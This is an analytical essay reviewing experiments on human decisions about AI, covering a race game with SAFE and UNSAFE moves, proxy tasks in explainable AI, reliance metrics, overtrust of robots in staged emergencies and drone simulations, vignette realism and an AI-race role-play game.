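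The direction of the effect seems more likely to carry over. If people like vague instructions because they can deny, even to themselves, having asked for something wrong, the threat of punishment could make such instructions more attractive, since the denial might also persuade a court. Köbis and colleagues mention rental-pricing software whose marketing promised to exploit "every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker for price fixing. A landlord who bought such a product wouldn't have to ask anyone to break the law. But this single case can't show that landlords would have behaved better if they had been forced to write the rules themselves.

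Köbis and colleagues recommend that designers avoid interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. They also recommend always giving people the option to do the task themselves, which 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would prefer in future. The first recommendation has stronger evidence because the researchers varied the interface at random, and the interface is something a software company can change. A company could also repeat the comparison with its own customers. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks left out collusion and other social pressures, and that people in other cultures may respond differently.

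### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han also paid participants for their choices, but those choices were less closely connected to AI. They asked players to imagine running a company in a "technological race" for supremacy. The instructions didn't mention AI, so the players weren't knowingly making decisions about it.

In each round, the two players chose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time. SAFE moved a player forward by 1 step and UNSAFE by 1.5. Each round also paid a few tokens, worth 2p each, depending on what both players chose.

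| Player's move | Tokens if the rival plays SAFE | Tokens if the rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1 | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | 2.4 | 2 |

UNSAFE paid 1.4 tokens more than SAFE in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The average length was therefore nine rounds, although the instructions mistakenly gave it as ten. The player who had moved furthest then won 100 tokens, or £2. If the players tied, they received 50 tokens each.

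Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback at the end of the race, losing everything they had earned in it, including the prize. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were UNSAFE multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 90% version, a player who won or tied after playing UNSAFE in a third of the rounds would face a 30% risk.

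### What one UNSAFE move is worth

In a nine-round race in the 90% version, if both players always choose SAFE, each earns 9 tokens from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59 with no risk.

Now suppose one player chooses UNSAFE once and the rival never does. The player finishes on 9.5 steps against the rival's 9 and wins the whole prize. Their earnings before any setback are

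8 × 1 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4 tokens.

One of their nine moves was UNSAFE, so the risk of a setback is 0.9 × 1/9, or 10%. They have a 90% chance of keeping their 110.4 tokens, so their expected earnings are about 99 tokens. The rival ends up with 8.6.

Choosing UNSAFE just once therefore raises the player's expected earnings from 59 tokens to 99, even in the most dangerous version of the game. Allowing for the random length of the race lowers the 99 to about 97, because one UNSAFE move is a larger share of a short race. People who kept choosing UNSAFE despite a 90% risk were not necessarily reckless, because a player faced that risk only by choosing UNSAFE every time and then winning or tying.

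The next table shows the first player's expected tokens for several ways of playing a nine-round race, calculated with the payoff formulas in the paper's supplement.

| How the two players behave | 10% version | 60% version | 90% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always SAFE | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| UNSAFE once, against a rival who is always SAFE | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always UNSAFE, against a rival who is always SAFE | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
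| Both always UNSAFE | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| SAFE once and then UNSAFE, against a rival who is always UNSAFE | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

In the 60% and 90% versions, the players face a dilemma. Each is tempted to get ahead with an UNSAFE move, but both do much worse if they always play UNSAFE than if they always play SAFE. In the 10% version, two players who always choose UNSAFE earn slightly more than two who always choose SAFE. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that two players earn more by always choosing SAFE only when the maximum risk is above about 13%. Below that, constant UNSAFE play is better for both players and hurts nobody else, so it is a poor model of the behaviour that worries people about AI companies.

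The bottom row of the table shows that losing the race can leave a player better off on average than winning it. A player who starts with SAFE and then always chooses UNSAFE stays half a step behind a rival who always chooses UNSAFE, and so loses the race, but keeps 16.6 tokens for certain. In the 90% version, the winner has 118.4 tokens and a 90% chance of losing them, which is worth only 11.8 tokens on average.

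This affects how to interpret the choices of players who fall behind. If they have no hope of catching up, choosing UNSAFE earns them 1.4 extra tokens a round and exposes them to no risk. In a real race, however, a company in second place can still release a dangerous product.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected data. This makes it harder to try many comparisons and then present a successful one as the one originally planned. The data supported neither of their two main hypotheses.

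The researchers had expected players to choose UNSAFE less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round onwards, players chose it 56.4% of the time in the 90% version and 55.8% in the 60% version. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the true difference could be as large as 6 or 7 percentage points in either direction. The data therefore make a large effect unlikely but don't rule out a modest one.

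The result is surprising given the incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies: always SAFE, always UNSAFE, and two that open with SAFE or UNSAFE and then copy the rival's last move. In the 60% version, the stable outcomes among players who maximise their earnings involve almost constant UNSAFE play. In the 90% version, the only stable outcome is for both players to open with SAFE and then copy each other, so neither ever chooses UNSAFE. Real players' choices did not differ in this way between the two versions. They may have found the game hard to analyse, or not cared enough about a couple of pounds to try.

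The other hypothesis was that players who liked risk would choose UNSAFE more often. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 tokens to a coin toss between 2 and 70. This choice didn't predict how they played the race. That may be because a single gamble is a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk, or because SAFE was also risky. A player who chose SAFE throughout could end up with 8.6 tokens instead of 59 if the rival chose UNSAFE once, so a cautious person might have chosen UNSAFE as protection.

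The researchers added the 10% version after early results led them to revise their theoretical model. Players chose UNSAFE 64% of the time in this version, about 8 percentage points more than in the others. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics. The gap may partly reflect the different collection dates or differences in who finished the study, since completion rates ranged from 66% in the 10% version to 81% in the 60% version.

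### Rivals' moves and race position

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data, and they state that their central findings are exploratory. Such findings can suggest what to test next, but they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because a researcher who examines enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose UNSAFE if their rival had just done so. In one regression, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, which means a player who would otherwise have chosen UNSAFE half the time would choose it about 70% of the time.

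Players may have been retaliating or trying to keep up, but the same pattern could arise if some pairs settled into UNSAFE play early on. In such a pair, nearly every UNSAFE move follows an UNSAFE move by the rival, even if neither player is still reacting to the other. The preregistered regression partly accounts for this by allowing each pair its own general level of UNSAFE play. Among players who had just chosen SAFE and were about level with their rival, the odds ratio for the rival's move is about 1.3, compared with 1.9 in the equivalent regression without this adjustment. The lower figure narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

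The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind in the race drives unsafe development, is less robust. When both players had just chosen SAFE, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing UNSAFE by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left the player's first move out of the regression (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen UNSAFE and the rival SAFE, the estimated effect was reversed, with slightly more UNSAFE play at larger leads. In the simplest regression, which averages over these situations, players who were ahead chose UNSAFE slightly more often than those behind, though this too could be due to chance.

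That average may mask a real effect of falling behind. Players get ahead by choosing UNSAFE, so those who choose it habitually tend to lead, which makes leaders look less cautious. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that a player's position and the rival's last move both depend on what happened earlier in the race, so the regressions show associations and can't isolate the effect of a single move.

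An experiment could isolate the effect of being ahead by giving randomly chosen players a head start of two steps. To test the effect of the rival's behaviour, researchers could randomly assign each player a recording of a rival's moves from an earlier race. They could avoid deception by telling players that the moves were recorded.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which people imitate strategies that earn more. Their model reproduced the broad pattern of more UNSAFE play in the 10% version and little difference between the other two. This match adds only modest support, because they chose the strategies after seeing how participants behaved and had only three versions of the game to match. The best fit also required a lot of random behaviour.

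### Does the race support a policy?

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation, not only on the risks to individual developers. That may be good advice, but their experiment did not vary competition. Every player had one rival and competed for the same prize, as the researchers point out. Some participants might have clicked UNSAFE just as often without a rival, because it paid more each round or they were curious.

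A comparison group without competition would have helped show whether competition caused the high rates of UNSAFE moves in the race. Suppose players in this group received 100 tokens for finishing, whether or not they won, and faced the same risk of a setback. In a nine-round game against a rival who always chose SAFE, a player who also chose SAFE throughout would earn 109 tokens. One UNSAFE move would still give an expected 99 tokens in the 90% version, but that would be a loss of 10 tokens, whereas in the race it is a gain of 40. If players in this group rarely chose UNSAFE, competition would be the likely cause of the high rates in the race. The race would provide little evidence about competition if they chose UNSAFE half the time. The lack of such a group weakens the study's internal validity, and recruiting chief executives as players wouldn't fix that.

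The case that competition weakens safety currently depends more on theory. The Harris School of Public Policy describes a formal model in which companies competing for an enormous reward have an incentive to cut corners, even though all of them might prefer a slower and safer race. In the model, a company that credibly commits to moving more cautiously can lead its competitors to slow down too. The race experiment didn't test this, since players couldn't communicate or make commitments. Evidence about how real laboratories respond to their rivals would also bear on the question more directly than choices in a game.

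Another problem is that the setback fell only on the player who had taken the risk, which limits how far the results apply to decisions outside the game. Randomising everything would not have solved this. Fernández Domingos and Han list it among their limitations and explain that they focused on private risk to isolate individual incentives.

We can't correct for this by assuming that real decision-makers would be more or less careful than the players. Some people who would gamble with their own bonus would refuse to gamble with a stranger's safety. But a company that doesn't pay for the damage it causes has a financial reason to take more risks than one that does. The experiment can't show which of these effects is stronger, because no player had to choose between winning and protecting someone else.

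The small prize also makes it uncertain how far the results apply to real decisions. For £2, players may have treated the race as entertainment and chosen UNSAFE to make it more exciting. Executives with a company to lose might be more cautious, or more desperate to win. Researchers could partly test the effect of stakes by raising the prize to £20 or £200 for a random half of the players. If behaviour stayed the same, the small stakes would be less of a worry, though £200 is still far less than a company is worth.

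Making the harm fall on outsiders would be cheaper. In the tax study, participants who cheated took money from the Red Cross. In a race, each player could similarly start with a donation set aside for a charity, and a setback would destroy the donation instead of the player's earnings. The harm would still be small, but a player who chose UNSAFE would risk the charity's money for their own gain.

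## Do easier tasks predict how people will rely on AI advice?

The AI race did not involve an actual AI system. At work, people more often get recommendations from AI that they can accept or overrule. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains that full automation is often undesirable in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where failures can be dangerous. Organisations therefore use AI for recommendations and leave the final decision to a person.

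Human review protects people only if reviewers notice bad advice. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 recommendations a system makes each year are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 100 get through, but if they catch only 40%, 300 do. Researchers often estimate how well people catch errors from short tasks that online workers do for a few dollars. If people catch 80% of the errors in such a task but only 40% at work, researchers will underestimate the number that get through by two thirds.

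### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed three levels for evaluating explanations, which are the reasons or evidence an AI system shows so that people can check its output.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | The real task, or a shorter part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help |
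| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | People read an explanation and predict the system's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A calculation about the model | Researchers check how few features the model uses |

Methods lower in the table cost less but give weaker evidence about the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim think simplified tasks suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure. Calculations without human participants make sense once earlier experiments have shown that people can understand that type of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which features of the real task a simplified one has to keep.

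They used the word "proxy" for the level without people. Other researchers also use "proxy task" for a task that people do in place of the decision the system is meant to support. Predicting the system's output is a common example. If an explanation shows how a system works, people who read it should be able to predict what the system will decide. But someone who could predict a system's mistakes may still not bother to look for them.

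### Predicting the AI and making the decision

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a proxy task produces the same results as the decision it replaces. In each of two online experiments, American adults looked at 24 photographs of meals while a simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The system was wrong about six of the meals.

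Everyone in the first experiment and most people in the second saw two types of explanation, one in each half of the session. One type showed four other meals that the system classed as similar. The other listed the main ingredients that the system had identified, sometimes wrongly. It might list avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

In the first experiment, the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the system would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the system's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help. The table compares the two types of explanation in each task.

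| | Predicting the AI: similar meals | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Making the decision: similar meals | Making the decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this version of the system | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI had made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the system's output trusted and preferred the version with similar meals, while people who made the decision trusted and preferred the version with ingredients. The differences in trust were small but statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

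Trust was also a poor guide to performance within the decision task. People trusted explanations that showed the ingredients more than ones that showed similar meals. But when the system was wrong, which is when a safeguard matters, they gave the right answer only 48% of the time with the ingredients, compared with 63% with similar meals. Overall accuracy hid this difference, because people did about equally well with both explanations when the system was right.

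In the proxy task, people predicted the system's mistakes equally well with both explanations, so their accuracy scores didn't show which explanation would help people catch errors. Trust ratings in the proxy task were higher for the explanation that turned out to help. A designer who followed those ratings would have made the safer choice, but one case isn't enough to tell whether that was more than luck.

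People with no help got 46% of the yes-or-no questions right, about what they would have got by guessing. Those who saw recommendations with explanations got 74% right, but someone who accepted every recommendation would have got 75%. On average, human judgement added nothing to the system's accuracy. Lai and colleagues warn that people may rely on AI more when a task is hard for them, so results from such a task may not apply where people outperform the system. An experienced dietitian, for example, might have had good reason to overrule this system.

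### Attention to the AI

Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the reversal. In the proxy task, people answered questions about the AI system, so they had to study its explanation. When people make their own decision, they can study the explanation, ignore the system or simply accept its answer. Earlier research suggests people avoid mental effort when they can, even in medical diagnosis.

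The effort each task required could explain both rankings. In the proxy task, 61% of people said the ingredient lists took more thought. They couldn't avoid that effort, so they may have preferred the easier explanation. In the decision task, people could skip the ingredient list and accept the recommendation, and a detailed list may have made the system look competent.

This account fits a smaller study in which eleven people made the same decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about each explanation presumably made them attend to it. However, the sample was too small to settle the matter, and most participants were graduate students.

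The two online experiments differed in more than attention. Buçinca and colleagues recruited separate groups and paid $2 for one task and $5 for the other. Participants saw the true fat content only in the proxy task and the system's recommendation only in the decision task. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers could have everyone make the decision but require a random half to answer a question about the explanation first.

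Even the "actual" decision had no consequences, since nobody ate the meals. Buçinca and colleagues place that task at the top level of evaluation because ordinary people are the intended users of a nutrition app. Their study shows that two laboratory tasks can produce different results for the same system, but it doesn't measure how well either task predicts decisions in a hospital.

### How researchers measure reliance now

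*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance, most from 2023 to 2025. It includes only studies that measured how people behaved when advice was right or wrong, so it can't show how common proxy tasks and trust ratings still are. It does show that measuring behaviour hasn't brought more professionals into the experiments, since 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers. Seven simulated the AI. Half of the papers list the use of lay participants or tasks unrelated to their expertise as a limitation.

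Simulating the AI lets researchers decide exactly how often the system fails and show everyone the same mistakes. But Lai and colleagues point out that the complex behaviour of a real model is hard to imitate. If a real system tends to fail on unusual cases that also confuse people, an experiment with obvious mistakes will make human review look more effective than it is.

Measuring reliance is also harder than counting how often people agree with the AI. Someone who gives the same wrong answer as the system may have followed it, or may have made the same mistake independently. In 20 of the studies, participants therefore answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. This lets researchers calculate two rates:

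- relative self-reliance: how often people keep a correct answer when the AI gives a wrong one;
- relative AI reliance: how often people replace a wrong answer when the AI gives the correct one.

A reviewer who always defers to the AI scores 0% on self-reliance and 100% on AI reliance, and one who never defers scores the reverse. Good judgement requires high scores on both.

Measuring reliance by having people answer before they see the system's recommendation may change how much they rely on it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made their best decisions when they had to commit to an answer first. At work, the recommendation often appears together with the case. When it does, the standard experiment probably underestimates how often people accept bad advice, because it includes a safeguard that the workplace lacks.

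Most experiments are also short. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision task, people judged 24 meals in about ten minutes and met an error every few questions. A radiologist may use the same system for years and see few obvious errors. This could make her less watchful, or she may learn where the system tends to fail. Raees and Papangelis say few studies have examined how reliance develops over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes experimental designs for measuring how an algorithm's effect changes as the same person makes more decisions with it.

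### Lay people and professionals

Professionals may use advice differently from crowd workers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount even good advice, while novices tended to follow even poor advice. For example, professional forecasters gave less weight to algorithms than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. If doctors behave like these forecasters, experiments on crowd workers will overestimate how often doctors accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI system and underestimate how often they reject a correct one.

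Habits may contribute to this. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025), a case study of graphic designers, notes that professionals have established routines and struggle to fit AI into them. Motivation could matter too. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested ways of helping members of the public judge whether an AI system's output was true. It suggests that professional data curators might accept the system's explanations less readily, because they know the material and care more about the result.

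*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found a different pattern among 20 people at one organisation. Seven of the eight people with high expertise in data science were relatively willing to delegate work to AI, compared with seven of the twelve with low expertise. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. The expertise score also included how often people used AI in their work, so people keen to use AI were more likely to count as experts.

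These studies don't show how much results from crowd workers would differ from those of professionals. Lai and colleagues recommend testing people with different levels of expertise. Researchers could give doctors and lay people the same cases with the same good and bad advice, then compare how often each group relies on each kind. They would need to choose the cases carefully, because a scan that a doctor finds easy may be meaningless to a lay person.

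### Predicting a chatbot's choices

People can also hand over a decision completely, as some participants in the die-roll experiments did. To do this sensibly, they need to know roughly what the machine will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people can predict this. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine economic choices involving small sums, such as how much to bet on a gamble or give to a stranger. They then predicted what a chatbot would choose on average when asked to decide for a user. Each prediction within 10% of the correct answer earned them 10 cents.

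The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The table shows four of the problems.

| Problem | People's own average | Average prediction for the chatbot | Chatbot's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
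| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the other player always pays more | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction of the chatbot's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the chatbot chose. Participants also expected the chatbot to resemble them personally. For each extra token out of 100 that someone gave away, they predicted the chatbot would give about 0.35 tokens more. Generous people also predicted more generosity in a problem they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. This tendency was not significantly weaker among heavy users of AI.

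The researchers then asked 300 new people to predict other people's choices. The new participants projected their own preferences about as strongly as the original participants had, so people don't do this only with AI. But their average predictions were far more accurate, because other people's choices were similar to their own.

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how misjudging an AI system can lead people to delegate too much. Suppose the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from what the user would have chosen with full information. Getting that information isn't worthwhile, so the user can either follow a habit, with an average loss of 1, or delegate to an AI system whose choices are 2.1 units from the ideal. Delegating would produce a loss of 2.1², or about 4.4. The user thinks the system is only half as far off as it is and expects a loss of 1.05², or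 about 1.1, which is still more than 1, so the user keeps to the habit.

Now the developer improves the system, and its choices are only 1.9 units from the ideal. The user expects a loss of 0.95², or about 0.9, and delegates. The actual loss is 1.9², or about 3.6. The user is worse off with the better system, because the improvement led them to rely on it before it was good enough.

The experiment didn't test this outcome, because participants never had the chance to delegate. Their task was a proxy task of the kind that Buçinca and colleagues criticised, because it paid people to think about the AI. Someone who delegates a real decision may not make any prediction.

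The results for GPT-4o may not apply to other models either. The researchers made it answer without first reasoning in writing, and a few of the predictions were closer to other models' choices than to people's choices. He and colleagues expect people's tendency to project their own preferences to last longer. If people with different preferences all expect the same system to choose as they would, most of them must be wrong, however good the system is.

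### A staged fire and a simulated drone

All these tasks had low stakes, and Lai and colleagues warn that findings about reliance in such tasks may not hold when the stakes are high. Researchers can't put participants in real danger, but some have tried to make them feel that a mistake would matter.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), participants interacted with a guide robot before a staged emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. They could then follow the robot or find their own way out. To the researchers' surprise, all 26 followed it, even though half had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier.

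With only 13 people in that half, the true rate of following could be as low as about 75%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers also considered whether participants followed the robot because they sensed they were safe, were being polite or thought the experiment required it. In further tests, the only way the researchers found to stop people following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency, and some people followed it even then.

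Alan Wagner, a member of the team, continued to study evacuations and again concluded that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't (*Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner, 2024). He also worked on a simulation of drone warfare, which *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images flash past, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the robot's responses were random. According to UC Merced's *Study*, the researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone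 strike, and urged them to treat the exercise as real.

In the first experiment, the 135 participants' initial answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and accuracy in those rounds fell to 53.8%. They also went against their first judgement in 61.9% of decisions about firing. They almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy over all rounds fell only to about 63%.

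Half the participants met a physical robot and half saw it projected on a screen. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their answers, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large difference. In a second experiment, with 423 participants according to the Houston Herald, people trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots slightly more than the least humanlike.

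Participants may have been reasonable to listen to the robot. It said that it could process images but might be wrong, and nobody told participants which of their answers were correct. The robot disagreed with them in half of the rounds, while a perfect robot would have disagreed only when they were wrong, in about 28% of rounds. But participants didn't know their own error rate, so they could hardly have noticed that the robot disagreed too often. They were also more likely to change an answer when they felt unsure of it or when it was wrong.

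The published figures imply that when the robot disagreed, participants gave up about 53% of their correct answers (a relative self-reliance of about 47%) and about 72% of their wrong ones (a relative AI reliance of about 72%). If they behaved the same way with a robot that was right 90% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, their accuracy would rise from 72% to about 86%. Under the same assumptions, their accuracy would stay at 72% with a robot that was right about two thirds of the time.

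The same willingness to change an answer would therefore do harm if the adviser is bad but help if it is fairly reliable. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was meant to create a sense of grave stakes, not to copy how armed forces identify targets. To estimate how many wrongful strikes a real system would cause, researchers would need to know how often it errs on the cases its operators find difficult and how often those operators rely on its advice.

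## Does a more realistic setup give a more trustworthy answer?

The simulated drone strike was meant to feel grave rather than to look like real targeting. Experiments can be realistic in either way. An experiment has surface realism if its setting looks right, and psychological realism if the same considerations drive the choice in the experiment and in the real decision it is meant to represent.

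People who lie about die rolls to earn a few cents are more likely to dodge train fares, even though the two situations look nothing alike, presumably because both involve choosing between honesty and a small gain. By contrast, Buçinca and colleagues' two experiments used the same kinds of meal photographs and explanations but produced opposite preferences, probably because participants were attending to different things.

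A mock boardroom with lifelike safety reports looks realistic, even if nothing is at stake. But if executives are torn between beating a rival and protecting outsiders, a plain on-screen race that puts a charity's money at risk is closer to their decision, because players must choose between improving their chance of winning and protecting the charity's money. The boardroom would be better for studying how a group handles a long and ambiguous report.

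### What added detail does to an effect

Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, tested how the amount of detail in a vignette affects the results. They distinguished three ways a scenario can be abstract: it can be openly hypothetical, have unnamed or invented actors, or leave out background. They then repeated three well-known survey experiments from political science and randomly varied these features.

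| Topic | What the original experiment varied | What Brutger and colleagues added | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Whether a politician from the respondent's own party or the other party endorsed a policy | A famous, little-known or invented politician | 4,039 |
| Trade | How much the United States and another country gained or lost from a deal | No extra background, irrelevant background, or background likely to affect opinions | 4,491 |
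| Nuclear weapons | Whether a conventional attack had a 45% or 90% chance of success | A long or short story, set in Syria, Bolivia, the invented Malaguay or an unnamed country | 4,462 |

All three original effects appeared again, and extra background made them smaller without reversing them. The longer story weakened the effect in the nuclear experiment. In the trade experiment, the effect shrank significantly when the added background was likely to affect opinions, but not when it was irrelevant. That alone doesn't show that the two kinds of background influence the effect differently.

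Brutger and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to memory. Respondents who read more background were worse at recalling the detail the researchers had varied. Suppose a warning raises opposition to an AI model's release by 20 percentage points among people who remember it, and has no effect on anyone else. If 90% remember it, the measured effect is 18 points. If a longer story cuts that share to 60%, the effect falls to 12 points, although the warning is just as persuasive to those who remember it.

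Whether the smaller effect is closer to the truth depends on the real decision being studied. A voter who hears about a failed safety test among the day's other news may soon forget it, so the long story may give a better estimate for voters. A chief executive deciding on a release would have the test result in front of her and advisers to remind her of it, so the short story may be closer to her situation. Brutger and colleagues recommend sparse scenarios for showing that an effect exists and more detailed ones for learning how much it matters alongside other considerations.

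Changing the country made no significant difference in the nuclear experiment, but in the immigration experiment, endorsements by Joe Biden or Donald Trump had stronger effects than endorsements by an invented politician. A vignette about "Company A" may therefore understate how strongly people would react to a warning from a company head they already admire or dislike.

Telling respondents that a scenario was hypothetical made no detectable difference either. This is consistent with the mouse experiment, in which real choices differed from imagined ones. The students with the mice had to act, whereas someone who reads that a scenario is real still only answers a question. Only the immigration experiment included a version presented as real. The other two compared openly hypothetical scenarios with implicitly hypothetical ones.

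### Repairing the driverless-car dilemma

The Moral Machine used cartoons and gave users unlimited time to choose between two fatal outcomes. In November 2021, one team ran a version with more realistic pictures and a "no preference" option. Its 406 participants each judged eight dilemmas in which a car could either continue or swerve to spare pedestrians and put its passengers at risk. The team randomly assigned each participant a viewpoint (inside the car, as a pedestrian or as an observer) and either unlimited time or 15 seconds per dilemma.

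Participants wanted the car to swerve in 62.5% of answers, wanted it to continue in 18.6%, and had no preference in 18.9%. Time pressure made them more likely to choose swerving. Viewpoint had no significant effect, although an earlier virtual reality study found that people who took the pedestrian's position were more inclined to protect themselves.

The team concluded that the third option had changed people's responses considerably. But every participant had that option, so there was no two-option group for comparison. Bigman and Gray's experiment is better evidence on this point, because they assigned the extra option at random. "No preference" is also ambiguous, since people could choose it because they object to the question or because they don't care. The team ruled out an emergency stop because people in an earlier survey had preferred one whatever the circumstances. This made the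 dilemmas harder to avoid, but it removed an answer that many people would probably have given.

A time limit makes the survey more like driving but less like writing a rule for cars, which engineers and regulators have months to do. A driver's reflex is therefore a poor guide to the rule they should adopt. Time pressure would suit a study of how human drivers behave, though 15 seconds is far longer than most emergencies allow.

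*Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios* (Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević, 2023) discusses attempts to add realism with virtual reality. In one study, participants driving a virtual car had to choose which of two obstacles to hit, and their choices resembled the Moral Machine's results. In a preliminary study by another team, drivers tended to hit a child who was crossing illegally rather than three pedestrians on the pavement, but their choices shifted sharply towards protecting the child when they had time to think.

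Cecchini and colleagues argue that these studies still rely on an unrealistic choice between two sets of lives. They propose studying ordinary traffic decisions instead. In one of their scenarios, a car approaches a stop sign. The scenario varies whether the driver tends to help or harm others on the road, whether the driver stops, and whether the car arrives safely or has a collision. This gives eight versions, and each participant rates the moral acceptability of one. The design can therefore separate the effects of the driver's character, conduct and luck.

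Ordinary driving decisions deserve attention because self-driving cars make them constantly, so a rule about how closely to pass cyclists will affect far more people than a rule about whom to hit when the brakes fail. Cecchini and colleagues add that serious crashes usually follow smaller bad decisions. But their participants would watch the car without driving it, so the study would measure judgement rather than behaviour. The researchers also expect character and conduct to influence participants' judgements more than consequences do because the stakes are low, which is a reason to doubt that the results would hold for fatal crashes.

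Studies of AI companies face the same trade-off. A researcher could observe whether engineers rerun a failed test before a minor software update. The decision would be real, but the researcher might learn little from it about whether the same engineers would delay releasing a model that could attack a power grid.

### Experts around a table

Role-play includes the other people whom most experiments leave out. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI development, players act as government leaders and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game typically lasts four to five hours and has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says in *Intelligence Rising* that the designers wanted decision-makers to test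 their assumptions about AI.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experiences of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. According to Axios's summary of the findings, the companies generally ended up racing each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI.

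Fernández Domingos and Han's two-button race couldn't have produced either result, because its players had no government to reassure, no way to say one thing and do another, and no army. A role-play can reveal options and sequences of events that a researcher hadn't thought to include, and the role-play game's designers had this use in mind. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which presented the game at an early stage, lists critical decision points and research gaps among the things role-play can uncover.

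It is much harder to learn from these games what causes a race. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. To test this, researchers would have to introduce a change of government in randomly chosen games and compare them with the others. The published findings are based on facilitators' experience, which doesn't include such a comparison.

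Even a randomised test would need more than 43 games. Players in the same game influence one another, so each game counts as one observation, however many people take part. If 21 games had a change of government and 22 didn't, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if it changed the frequency of races by about 40 percentage points.

Facilitators add further uncertainty because they decide what happens when players try something the rules don't cover. In an earlier version of the paper, Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) acknowledge that facilitators have discretion and biases. A facilitator who expects a race may unintentionally make racing easier, and may also remember the games with races best. Gruetzemacher hopes the game will help US officials see the need for coordination. It may do that well, but a game that teaches this lesson is a poor measure of how often coordination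 is needed.

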